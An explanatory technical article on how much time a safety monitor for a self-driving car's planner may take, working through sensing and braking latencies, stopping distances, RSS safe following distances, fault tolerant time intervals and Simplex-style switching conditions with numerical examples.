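# Fast and slow monitors for a driving planner: when to stop an action at once and when to review a sequence first

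## How a planner drives and where a monitor can step in

The planner in a self-driving vehicle is the software that decides where the vehicle should go over the next few seconds. Its output, called a plan, is a path with a speed for each point along it. Some vehicles use hand-written rules to produce the plan, and others use a neural network. Either method can produce a bad plan, such as one that steers towards a cyclist or fails to slow for a red light. Developers therefore often add a monitor, a separate network or program that judges the plan and can trigger an intervention, usually braking.

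A fast monitor checks each plan before the vehicle acts on it, using the evidence available within a few hundredths of a second. A slow monitor waits for more evidence or spends longer on its analysis, so it finishes after the planner has issued several more plans. Its result should be better but may come too late to be useful. How much delay is acceptable depends on the machinery between the camera and the brakes.

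### From camera image to brake pressure

Driving software runs as a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, planning, steering and braking. When a van starts to pull out ahead of a car travelling at 64 km/h, or 17.9 metres a second, the car's sensors first have to capture the van in their next frame. This can take up to 100 milliseconds for a lidar (a laser scanner) that sweeps the scene ten times a second. Perception software then turns the raw data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, while localization software works out where the car itself is. The planner uses both to produce a plan. A tracking controller compares the car's motion with the plan and computes steering and braking commands. Motors, pumps and valves turn those commands into movement at the wheels.

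These stages run at different rates. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes one configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which timers trigger perception every 100 ms and the controller every 30 ms. The controller therefore sends about three commands for each perception update. Autoware also offers a learned planner, which issues ten plans a second by default.

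Latency, the time from an input's arrival to the output that depends on it, is much longer than those timers suggest. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed Autoware on a full-size autonomous vehicle, from sensor data to driving decision:

| Stage | Mean (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of sensor data | 91 | 127 |
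| Localization | 31 | 67 |
| Perception | 281 | 396 |
| Planning | 119 | 198 |
| Total | 522 | 789 |

At 64 km/h, the car travels 9.3 metres in the mean total time. The worst case in the same measurements is 1,418 ms, but that is the sum of each stage's worst case, just as the 789 figure is the sum of the four figures above it. The stages may not all be slow in the same cycle, so a loop that slow may never have occurred. Passing messages between programs took about 369 ms of the mean, and He and Shi estimate that a shared-memory scheme would reduce the total to 290 ms. The half-second mean comes from one open-source system on one vehicle, and better engineering should reduce it.

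A planner that reasons in words takes longer to produce a plan. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a single network to turn camera images into a path and writes a short explanation along the way. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured its planning time at 717 ms per plan on one graphics processor and reduced it to 151 ms.

The brakes come last, and they build up force gradually. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models this as a first-order lag:

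da/dt = (a_cmd − a) / τ

Here a is the actual deceleration, a_cmd is the commanded deceleration and τ is a time constant. With τ at 100 ms, the brakes reach 63% of the commanded deceleration after 100 ms and 95% after 300 ms. Manufacturers tend to quote the time until the wheels lock. Bosch's *Integrated power brake* takes up to 150 ms, while Vehicle Dynamics International's *Brembo updates brake by wire system for 100ms response* gives 100 ms for Brembo's electronic system, compared with 300 to 500 ms for conventional brakes. Steering is no faster. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimated the delay between command and steering movement on a remotely driven test vehicle at about 270 ms, by subtracting the other delays from the total.

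These figures come from different vehicles, so their sum is only a rough estimate. An average wait for the sensor, half a second of computing, a controller cycle and 150 ms of brake build-up add up to about three quarters of a second. Even without a monitor, the car covers 13 metres in that time.

### Why the planner keeps replacing its plan

Autoware's *Planning component design* describes plans that usually cover 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The first version of Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model takes the last four images from each of four cameras and produces 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second.

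In receding-horizon planning, the car carries out only the start of each plan before a new one replaces it. At ten plans a second, it carries out the first 0.1 seconds of a 10-second plan, or 1%. With Alpamayo 1.5, which takes 717 ms per plan, the share is about 11%.

The plan has to be long because the consequences of driving decisions take time to appear. A car at 17.9 metres a second that brakes at a moderate 3 m/s² needs six seconds to stop, so a two-second plan can be free of collisions and still leave no room to stop behind a queue. The planner replaces the plan early because the far end is mostly a guess about what other people will do, and the planner can correct that guess as new images arrive. If the next plan is late, the car can keep following the unused part of the old one. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a Toyota Corolla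 around a course of cones in a parking lot. In an early version of their system, a single 400 ms delay was enough to use up a plan, and during one run with repeated delays the controller had no valid plan for 2.7% of its cycles.

Replacing plans quickly also limits the harm one bad plan can do. Suppose a planner produces ten plans a second, and one of them commands a swerve with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². The displacement is ½at², so the car moves 1.5 centimetres sideways in 0.1 seconds, and the next plan can then correct it. Ten such plans in a row move the car 1.5 metres, a hundred times as far, which puts part of it in the next lane. Slow steering also helps, since wheels that need a quarter of a second to respond will barely react to a command that lasts a tenth of a second.

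*Online Latency Monitoring of Time-Sensitive Event Chains in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Peeck, Schlatow and Ernst, similarly allows for some missed deadlines. It treats the chain from perception to control as having "weakly-hard" constraints, meaning that the chain can tolerate an occasional missed deadline but not too many close together.

One bad plan can be enough to cause harm. The intervention deadline is the last moment at which braking still prevents the harm. If it falls while a plan that fails to brake is in force, that plan uses up 1.8 metres that the car needed for stopping. A planner that replaces its plans slowly loses most of the protection that frequent replanning provides. The models in *DrivingBench* issued commands that could run for 5 to 60 seconds. On its best attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 ordered a far too gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last camera frame, and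 the safety driver had to brake.

Bad plans are also likely to come in runs. Li and colleagues point out that three of the four frames per camera in Alpamayo 1.5's input were already there at the previous step. A planner that mistakes a shadow for open road at one step will therefore probably make the same mistake at the next.

### In the path, beside it or behind it

A monitor can sit between the planner and the controller and check every plan that passes through. Autoware's *Planning Validator* does this as the last module before control. It checks a plan's shape and age, and whether following it would lead to a collision at an intersection or with a vehicle behind. When a plan fails, the validator can be configured to send the last valid plan instead, with or without gentle braking, but by default it sends the failed plan on unchanged and reports the fault. *10 AI Lessons from Driving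 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a stricter monitor, a separate AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop".

A monitor in this position can act before any part of a plan takes effect, but its check delays every plan, good or bad, on the way to the controller. At 64 km/h, a car travels 0.9 metres during a 50 ms check, which is usually acceptable. With a two-second check, the car would always be acting on a view of the road two seconds older than necessary. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that the computing time of a safety measure can make a correct decision useless.

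A monitor beside the planner avoids that delay. The plan goes straight to the controller while the monitor checks it separately, and the monitor can override it by braking or by switching to a simpler controller. TIER IV's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)*, a module for Autoware, predicts the vehicle's path from its motion sensors or from the controller's output and compares that path with detected obstacles. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a production car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which an end-to-end AI driving system runs in parallel with a classical safety system. A monitor in this position can act before a plan takes effect only if it is faster than the brakes or steering. If it needs 50 ms and they need 150 ms, it can cancel most of a bad command before the car responds. If it needs half a second, the car starts to carry out the bad plan and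 the monitor can only cut off the rest.

The last place for a monitor is behind the planner, where it reviews a record of what the planner has already done. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic, which analyses driving logs and flags poor driving so that the company can retrain its driving software. A monitor in this position cannot stop the plan it is reviewing, because the vehicle has already acted on it. But an onboard monitor that reviews the last two seconds of plans can still block the next one, so it can end a run of bad plans after it has started. Most slow monitors that are meant to intervene during a drive have to work this way.

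### Frequent verdicts can still be late

Update rate is how often outputs come. It is easily confused with latency because in the simplest systems latency determines the update rate. In Alpamayo 1.5, for example, a latency of 717 ms gives 1.4 plans a second, and 151 ms gives 6.6. Most driving software overlaps its work instead. *COLA* (2023) describes the stages of such software as a pipeline that run in parallel where they can, so perception can start on a new frame while the planner is busy with an older one. Outputs can therefore come at shorter intervals than the time each one takes to produce.

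A monitor might need two seconds to judge a plan but run on a computer that can make twenty such judgements at once, starting a new one every tenth of a second. The verdict on the plan issued at 0.0 seconds arrives at 2.0, and the verdict on the next plan at 2.1. The monitor therefore gives ten verdicts a second, each two seconds late. By the time the first verdict arrives, the planner has issued twenty more plans and the car has travelled 36 metres. The longest wait between the start of a danger and the first verdict that takes it into account is one update interval plus the latency, here 2.1 seconds. Doubling the rate to twenty verdicts a second would shorten this wait by 0.05 seconds, while halving the latency would shorten it by one second.

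A monitor can be late because it waits for more plans or because it reasons longer about one, and the remedies are different. If it needs n plans in a row, issued T seconds apart, and then takes L seconds to judge them, its verdict comes (n − 1)T + L seconds after the first plan. With five plans at 0.1-second intervals and a 20 ms check, that is 0.42 seconds. Faster hardware hardly helps, because the monitor spends 0.40 seconds of that waiting for plans. When a monitor spends two seconds reasoning about a single plan, a faster chip or a shorter chain of reasoning does reduce the delay. In Alpamayo 1.5, generating the text of the explanation, around 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), took 272 of the 717 ms. Li and colleagues reduced this to 58 ms with a small extra model that drafts several tokens at once for the main model to check.

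General-purpose models are much slower than that. Ramabadran and colleagues measured a median of 4.9 seconds between GPT-6 Astra's previous action and its next driving command, and 22.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1. Both models ran through ordinary agent software on a laptop with a phone connection, so a purpose-built system would be faster. Even at around walking pace, the car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and the moment its command took effect. Waymo uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text, to give its driver hints about unusual scenes, but calls them "too slow for real-time control".

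The two kinds of delay also have different benefits. Waiting for more plans shows whether the planner's error persists. Longer reasoning about one scene may reveal that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, which a quick geometric check would miss however often it ran. A monitor that waits 0.4 seconds for five plans and then reasons for two seconds answers after 2.4 seconds.

### False alarms and missed detections

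A monitor raises a false alarm when it intervenes against a safe plan, and makes a missed detection when it lets an unsafe plan through. For a given monitor, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Many emergency-braking systems act when the time to collision, the time left before impact if nobody changes course, falls below a threshold. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) notes that setting this threshold too high makes a system hypersensitive. Some systems are deliberately less sensitive. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) attributes some late braking to a rule that holds the brakes off for as long as the driver could still steer clear, even after it is too late for braking alone to avoid the crash.

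Designers accept that risk because needless braking is itself dangerous, especially for whoever is behind. The 2021 review puts the time a human driver takes to notice a braking car and respond at 700 ms. If both cars then brake equally hard from 64 km/h, the gap between them shrinks by 12.5 metres, so a driver following half a second behind, with a gap of only 9 metres, would hit the car in front. A needless stop can also leave the vehicle standing in a junction or a fast lane.

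The number of plans makes this worse. Ten plans a second is 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one safe plan in 10,000, and brakes each time, will brake needlessly three or four times an hour. To brake needlessly only once in a thousand hours, it could raise just one false alarm in 36 million plans. Missed detections are a little easier to recover from, since if the planner repeats its error, the monitor can catch it a tenth of a second later. But the images will have barely changed, so a monitor that missed the error once will often miss it again.

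## Working out how long the monitor may take

A monitor would make fewer errors of either kind if it had unlimited time, but every hazard has an intervention deadline. Simple mechanics gives a rough estimate of that deadline. The monitor can use the time before it, minus what the sensors, computers and brakes need.

### One obstacle, worked in full

The calculation has to start from a named hazard, because the answer varies widely from one hazard to another. Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stalled van, with a planner that fails to brake for it. The designer needs the distance d at which the sensors can first reliably pick out the van, the car's speed v, and the deceleration a that the fallback (here, braking to a stop) will use. The monitor's share of the time is then

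t_monitor = (d − v²/2a) / v − t_sensing − t_computing − t_brakes

The term v²/2a is the stopping distance once the brakes are fully on. A car that decelerates at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2. Subtracting the stopping distance from d gives the distance the car can cover before it must be braking, and dividing by v converts that distance into a time.

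Suppose the van becomes visible at 50 m and the car brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Stopping takes 400/14 = 28.6 m. That leaves 21.4 m, which the car covers in 1.07 seconds. The typical delays of sensing, computing and brake build-up, added up earlier, take about 0.75 seconds of this, leaving 0.32 seconds for the monitor. Collecting three plans at 0.1-second intervals takes 0.2 seconds and checking them takes 0.02 seconds, so the total of 0.22 seconds fits.

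If the brakes come on δ seconds too late, the car hits the van at a speed of √(2avδ), so a delay of just 0.1 seconds means an impact at 19 km/h. A monitor that deliberately waited for one second, as the software did in the 2018 Tempe crash, would overrun its share by 0.68 seconds here, and the car would hit the van at about 50 km/h.

Designers can easily overestimate d. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for sensor wear over the vehicle's life. That distance is shorter than the one at which the van first appears in an image. A designer who uses a range defined this way should also check how much computing time it already covers, to avoid subtracting the same delay twice.

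The choice of deceleration, a, matters just as much. Braking at 3 m/s² would need 66.7 m, so a fallback that brakes this gently could not prevent the crash even if the monitor's verdict were instant. The same regulation treats a collision risk as imminent once braking below 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 m, so the car reaches that point half a second after the van comes into view. It then has another 0.57 seconds before braking at 7 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash.

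### City streets, motorways and wet roads

The table repeats the calculation for other roads, always subtracting 0.75 seconds for the other delays. It assumes braking of 7 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. The distances are illustrative. A negative share means that the car would hit the obstacle even if the monitor added no delay.

| Situation | Obstacle visible at | Time before full braking, dry (s) | Monitor's share, dry (s) | Monitor's share, wet (s) |
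|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled van, 72 km/h | 50 m | 1.07 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| City street, 50 km/h | 25 m | 0.81 | 0.06 | −0.34 |
| City street, 30 km/h | 25 m | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| Motorway, 120 km/h | 120 m | 1.22 | 0.47 | −0.48 |
| Motorway, 120 km/h | 200 m | 3.62 | 2.87 | 1.92 |

On the city street, if a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 25 m ahead, the monitor has time for one quick check at 50 km/h and more than a second and a half at 30 km/h. A slow monitor can still work at high speed if the sensors see far enough, as the last row shows. But a language model that needs five seconds or more is too slow in every row.

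Rain leaves no time for the monitor in three of the five cases. The table may still overstate the time available in rain, which can also shorten the distance at which a camera or lidar detects an obstacle. The car can recover the time by slowing down. In the van case, slowing from 72 to 63.5 km/h on the wet road restores the full 1.07 seconds.

Designers may also limit jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to protect standing passengers or to give the driver behind a moment to react. With a limit of 10 m/s³, the brakes need 0.7 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car is already slowing during that time, so a steady ramp loses only about half its duration, here 0.35 seconds. That is 0.2 seconds more than the 150 ms in the budget, and it cuts the monitor's share in the van case from 0.32 to 0.12 seconds. Brakes that follow the first-order lag described earlier lose about one time constant.

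If the obstacle is moving in the same direction, the closing speed replaces v. Suppose a car pulls in 15 m ahead, travelling 5 m/s slower, and then holds its speed. Braking at 7 m/s² to match its speed uses up 1.8 m of the gap, and closing the other 13.2 m takes 2.6 seconds, so the monitor gets about 1.9 seconds. Regulators have to decide when to start timing in such a case. The 2021 text of the UN regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, requires the system to avoid the collision only if, among other conditions, the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the point at which the rule measures the time to collision. The whole chain of delays without a monitor takes about the same time.

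### A safe distance behind another car

A monitor that relies on those 1.9 seconds is betting that the car in front will not brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, removed that bet by working out how much room a car needs if the one ahead brakes hard without warning. Their model, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The minimum safe distance is

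d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, the one under the planner's control, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time in seconds.
- a_accel is the strongest acceleration the rear car might apply during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after that.
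- b_max is the strongest braking expected of the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time in the worst case, when it accelerates throughout. The third is the rear car's stopping distance from the higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. The proof uses the fact that, when b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is narrowest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. So if the cars start apart and the rear car stops behind the front car, they never touch.

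Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes ρ as the time from the moment the front car starts braking to the moment the rear car starts its response. The monitor's delay is therefore part of ρ, along with sensing and computing. Hasuo quotes one set of values from the literature: 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a_accel, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. With both cars at 20 m/s and only ρ changing, the formula gives:

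| Response time ρ (s) | Safe distance (m) | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 34.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 48.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 56.5 | 2.8 |
| 2.75 | 118.8 | 5.9 |

The last row adds a two-second monitor to the usual 0.75 seconds of delay. Over the first second, each extra tenth of a second adds 3.0 to 3.3 m to the distance needed, although the car travels only about 2 m in that time. The rest comes from the assumed acceleration, because the car must brake from a higher speed. If the software prevents any acceleration until the monitor responds, the car needs 45 m instead of 56.5 m for a one-second response.

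The guarantee fails if the car in front stops more sharply than b_max, for instance because it hits something. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that an infinite b_max would remove this exception but would treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, even a 0.1-second response would then require a distance of 53 m, and traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values and allow different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. Reducing both braking figures by a quarter raises the distance needed with a one-second response from 56.5 to 68 m.

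When two cars are heading towards each other in one lane, the safe distance must include how far both travel during the response time, ρ. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the RSS rules, assumes worst-case behaviour from both cars for the whole of ρ before either brakes. With each car at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 61 m for a response time of 0.1 seconds and 104 m for one second.

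### Paying in distance or in speed

A designer can therefore make room for a slow monitor by leaving a longer gap or by driving more slowly. In the RSS example, a car that responds in one second but has a gap of only 28 m would be safe at 11.8 m/s, with the car ahead at the same speed, instead of 20. For a stationary obstacle, the highest safe speed is

v_max = a (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

where t is the total delay before full braking, including the monitor's share. With the van visible at 50 m and a two-second monitor, t is 2.75 seconds and the limit is 13.5 m/s, or 48 km/h. To keep driving at 72 km/h, the car would have to detect the van from 84 m away.

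The United Nations regulation makes a similar trade-off by defining a maximum operational speed, which the system selects according to what its sensors can do in the current conditions. The self-driving race car in *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) applies the same idea to its position data. It normally combines satellite positioning with motion sensors to update its position 100 times a second. If that estimate becomes too uncertain, the car falls back on satellite readings alone, at 20 a second, and slows down. At 150 mph, it would travel more than 10 feet between readings.

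Leaving a longer gap and slowing down both have drawbacks in traffic. Other drivers will pull into a gap of 119 m, which shortens it again, and a car doing 48 km/h where everyone else does 72 km/h is a hazard to the people behind it. Slowing down works best where it is brief and expected, such as on the approach to a crossing.

### The fault tolerant time interval

Car makers have a standard vocabulary for budgets like these. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to the hazardous event it could cause if no safety mechanism steps in. Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, set out the rule:

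detection time + reaction time < fault tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the fault until the system has detected and confirmed it, including any wait for further evidence. Reaction time runs from detection until the vehicle is in a safe state. If the vehicle must keep driving after a failure, the reaction includes handing control to a backup. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires every step of that handover to finish within the interval.

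If the planner ignores the van from the moment it becomes visible, the car hits it 2.5 seconds later. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 2.9 seconds, so no monitor can satisfy the rule if the safe state means standing still. Yet a car that is braking fully by 1.07 seconds stops short of the van, because braking also delays the impact. It is therefore sensible to end the interval at the intervention deadline and count full braking as the safe state. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the ISO timeline to connected devices, similarly defines the reaction as ending when the system reaches "a controlled state".

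Suppose a bad plan accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s² towards a vehicle 0.8 m away. The car would hit the vehicle 0.73 seconds after the swerve begins, but an equally strong correction has to begin within 0.52 seconds to cancel the sideways speed in time. A lag in the steering makes little difference, since it delays the swerve and the correction by about the same amount. The monitor therefore has about half a second from the first bad steering command, whatever the car's forward speed.

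Where the monitor runs also affects its time budget. Mauser and Wagner note that spreading a function over many control units adds latency, while moving it to one central computer removes some of that latency but creates a single point of failure. A monitor on the planner's own computer receives each plan sooner, but if that computer crashes, both fail.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guideline volume of the series, covers hazards from malfunctioning systems and excludes their nominal performance. A frozen monitor is a fault in this sense, but a neural planner that runs exactly as built and chooses a path into a cyclist may not be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a car with perfect hardware and bug-free software can still crash through bad driving decisions. The timing arithmetic applies to both cases, but meeting the standard does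 not show that a monitor catches bad plans in time.

### Budgeting for the slow cycles

The monitor's 0.32 seconds in the van example assumed typical delays. If the car instead has to wait the full 100 ms for the next sensor frame and each computing stage takes its 95th-percentile time, which adds up to 789 ms in Autoware, the monitor gets only 2 ms. That sum is pessimistic, but the extra time on faster cycles doesn't help a car that meets the van on a slow one.

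According to *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designing for the average case is unsafe and designing for a fixed worst case is too pessimistic, so timing limits should state the probability that a delay exceeds them. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of driving software that runs in remote data centres, gives a procedure for this. It first subtracts the fixed delays from the time budget. If no time remains, the design fails, however short the variable delays are. Otherwise, the variable delays must fit into the remaining time with at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an overrun. The calculation treats the variable delays as independent. This may be optimistic for a car, because a crowded junction, where bad plans do the most harm, can slow perception and planning at the same time.

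The choice of percentile greatly affects how often the monitor may be late. At ten verdicts a second, a monitor that meets its time limit 95% of the time is late every two seconds on average. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark, scores safety-critical tasks at the 99.9th percentile, which still allows 36 late verdicts an hour. The limit of 1 in 100,000 allows one every 2.8 hours. Stricter limits take longer to verify. The benchmark uses 99.9% partly so that a test takes about a day rather than weeks. At 1 in 100,000, it takes about 28 hours of continuous verdicts to see even ten late ones.

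A measurement can also mislead if it leaves out part of the delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) chose among public driving models for a full-scale vehicle. They measured latency on board, from the capture of the newest camera frame to the finished plan, and compared the 95th percentile with a deadline set in advance. Inference time covers only the network's own computation, so it is a lower bound on this latency, and they use it only to reject models. The two models with the highest benchmark scores missed the deadline when the full latency was measured, and neither completed a trip when the researchers let it drive.

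A monitor's predictability can matter more than its speed. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) compares ways of sharing a chip between driving and other tasks. Its preferred method keeps 99th-percentile latency steady near the deadline, even where a rival method's is lower, because stable latency within the limit is more important to a driving system than lower latency. Similarly, a monitor that always takes 200 ms fits the van's typical budget of 320 ms, but one that usually takes 50 ms and occasionally takes 600 ms does not.

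A monitor between planner and controller delays every plan, which sets a second limit on how long it may take. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several versions of a driving network with added delay. With delays of up to 100 ms, they completed at least 91% of routes. At 200 ms, they completed at most 8% and collided on 83 to 100% of runs. The threshold of around 150 ms is specific to those networks. Huang and colleagues explain part of why tolerance for delay varies. A controller that repeats an old command while it waits accumulates error, whereas one that follows the last plan using fresh measurements of the car's own motion tolerates delay much better. A monitor that meets the intervention deadline for every obstacle can therefore still make the car undrivable by delaying its plans too long.

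### Checking deadlines during the drive

Testing before release cannot rule out a late verdict, so the car also has to check the monitor's timing on the road. Every verdict should record when the sensors captured the frame it is based on. The car can then work out the verdict's age, including any time spent waiting in queues.

Peeck and colleagues divide the deadline for the whole chain into segments and monitor each one at run time. This reveals a delay earlier than checking only the final verdict, when little time remains to act. They tried this on an earlier version of Autoware. Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Multi-Deadline DAG Scheduling Model for Autonomous Driving Systems*, also split Autoware's overall limit into local deadlines, so they don't have to trace data through every queue and feedback loop. They evaluated the method on a synthetic workload, so how it behaves in a moving car is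 still unknown.

For the van, a full 100 ms wait for the sensor leaves 0.97 of the 1.07 seconds, counted from capture. Perception might then have to finish by 0.50 seconds, the plan by 0.65 and the verdict by 0.79, which leaves 30 ms for the controller to issue the command and 150 ms for braking to build up. If perception has not finished by 0.50 seconds, the car can detect a possible late verdict 0.29 seconds before the verdict is due.

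The check for a missing verdict must not wait for the verdict to arrive, because it would then never run if the monitor had crashed. In an emergency-braking example in *Maxwait* (2026), a timer starts the check whether or not the lidar and radar data have come in, so the program notices missing data within a bounded time even if the whole network has failed. The race car in *HALO* uses heartbeats, short messages that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The low-level hardware shuts off the engine if the heartbeat from the driving computer stops, and the car brakes to a halt if the one from the pit lane stops.

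Some safety proofs also depend on this kind of check. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) bases its monitor on a mathematical model in which every control cycle ends within a fixed time T. If a cycle runs longer, the proof no longer covers what the car does.

How the car should respond to a missed deadline depends on how much room it has. With the deadline set at the 99.9th percentile, braking fully after every late verdict would mean 36 emergency stops an hour. On a clear road the car can ease off the accelerator and wait for the next verdict. But if perception itself is late, the car has no current evidence that the road is still clear. It then has to assume that an obstacle stands just beyond the stretch it last checked. The distance left is the length of that stretch minus the distance covered since the check. The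 car has to start braking when the distance left equals its stopping distance plus the distance it will travel while the brakes build up.

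## Building a fast monitor that checks every plan

Once the designer knows how long a fast monitor may take, the next decision is what it should check in that time.

### What to check

The simplest checks need no view of the road. Harder and colleagues cap their race car's steering command at 24 degrees below 35 mph and lower the cap steadily to 10 degrees at 100 mph, because a sharp turn at high speed could make the car lose control. This check uses only the speed and the command, so it takes almost no time, but it can't detect whether the car is steering towards a wall.

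A collision check also needs the positions of obstacles, so it depends on perception. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, names three properties that a monitor should have. A verifiable monitor is small enough for engineers to prove it correct. An honest monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk, so it raises few false alarms. A sound monitor keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions, so it has few missed detections. Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can't have all three, because being both honest and sound requires perception software too complex to verify. Automatic emergency braking with a simple radar isn't sound, because it may act too late to prevent a crash. A monitor that applies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with the car's full perception system can be honest and sound, but nobody can verify the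 neural networks it relies on.

A monitor that uses the planner's perception software also shares that software's errors. If the software misses a cyclist, both the planner and the monitor will treat the road as clear.

### Choosing the fallback first

The Simplex architecture is the standard way to put an untrusted controller in charge of a machine. A complex controller, here the planner, normally drives. A simple, trusted controller is the fallback, and a decision module switches between them. Chow and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, which flies on a complex controller and has a simpler one, derived from the 747, to keep it within the older aircraft's limits.

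The designer has to choose the fallback before the switching rule, because the rule depends on what the fallback can do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within its safety limits from that state onward. If the fallback is to brake at 7 m/s², a car approaching a stalled van is in a recoverable state as long as the gap is at least the car's stopping distance. A fallback that can also steer around the van makes more states recoverable, but is harder to verify.

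Designers usually cannot compute the recoverable states exactly, so they approximate them. An overly generous estimate is unsafe, while an overly cautious one makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced this caution by giving a small wheeled robot several fallback controllers. They computed each controller's recoverable states in advance for many combinations of conditions, and the decision module assembled the relevant ones during the drive. The module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst.

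### Deriving the switching condition

Let h be the spare distance, which is the gap to the obstacle minus the distance the fallback needs to stop the car. The car is recoverable while h is zero or more. The monitor checks one plan per control loop, every Δ seconds, and each check takes L seconds.

Suppose the monitor accepts a plan. It checks the next plan Δ seconds later, and a rejection takes effect L seconds after that. The planner therefore stays in control for Δ + L seconds after the measurement behind the accepted plan, and the car must still be recoverable at the end of that time. If h can shrink by at most D metres a second, the monitor may accept a plan only while

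h ≥ D (Δ + L)

and must switch to the fallback as soon as h is smaller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the common version of this margin, the maximum rate of change times the length of one timestep. The L allows for a monitor whose check takes time.

The safety argument works one loop at a time. If the car starts in a recoverable state, every plan the monitor accepts leaves it recoverable when the next decision takes effect, and every rejection gives control to a fallback that can still keep it safe. This holds only if D and the stopping distance are accurate for the actual car and road.

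On a real car, sensing, computing and braking also take time. In the van example, the car travels at 20 m/s and needs 28.6 m to stop. With ten checks a second and a 50 ms monitor, Δ + L is 0.15 seconds. The other delays add 0.70 seconds, for a total of 0.85 seconds. The earlier figure of 0.75 seconds for these delays included the average wait for a sensor frame, which Δ already covers. At a steady speed, D is 20 m/s, so the monitor must reject any plan that fails to brake once the measured gap is below 28.6 + 20 × 0.85 = 45.6 m.

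If the sensors measure gaps of 50, 48, 46 and 44 m, the monitor accepts the first three plans and rejects the fourth. The brakes are fully on 0.75 seconds after the last measurement, when the van is 29 m away, so the car stops with 0.4 m to spare. Without the Δ + L term, the threshold would be 42.6 m, and the car would start full braking 27 m from the van and hit it at 17 km/h.

D also depends on what the monitor assumes about the planner. If the planner might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the fallback takes effect, the threshold rises to 51 m. The sensors first detect the van at 50 m, so the monitor could no longer guarantee a stop. The monitor can avoid this worst-case assumption by using the plan. The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) predicts the state one control period ahead from the complex controller's proposed action, and switches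 controllers only if that state lies outside the safe region.

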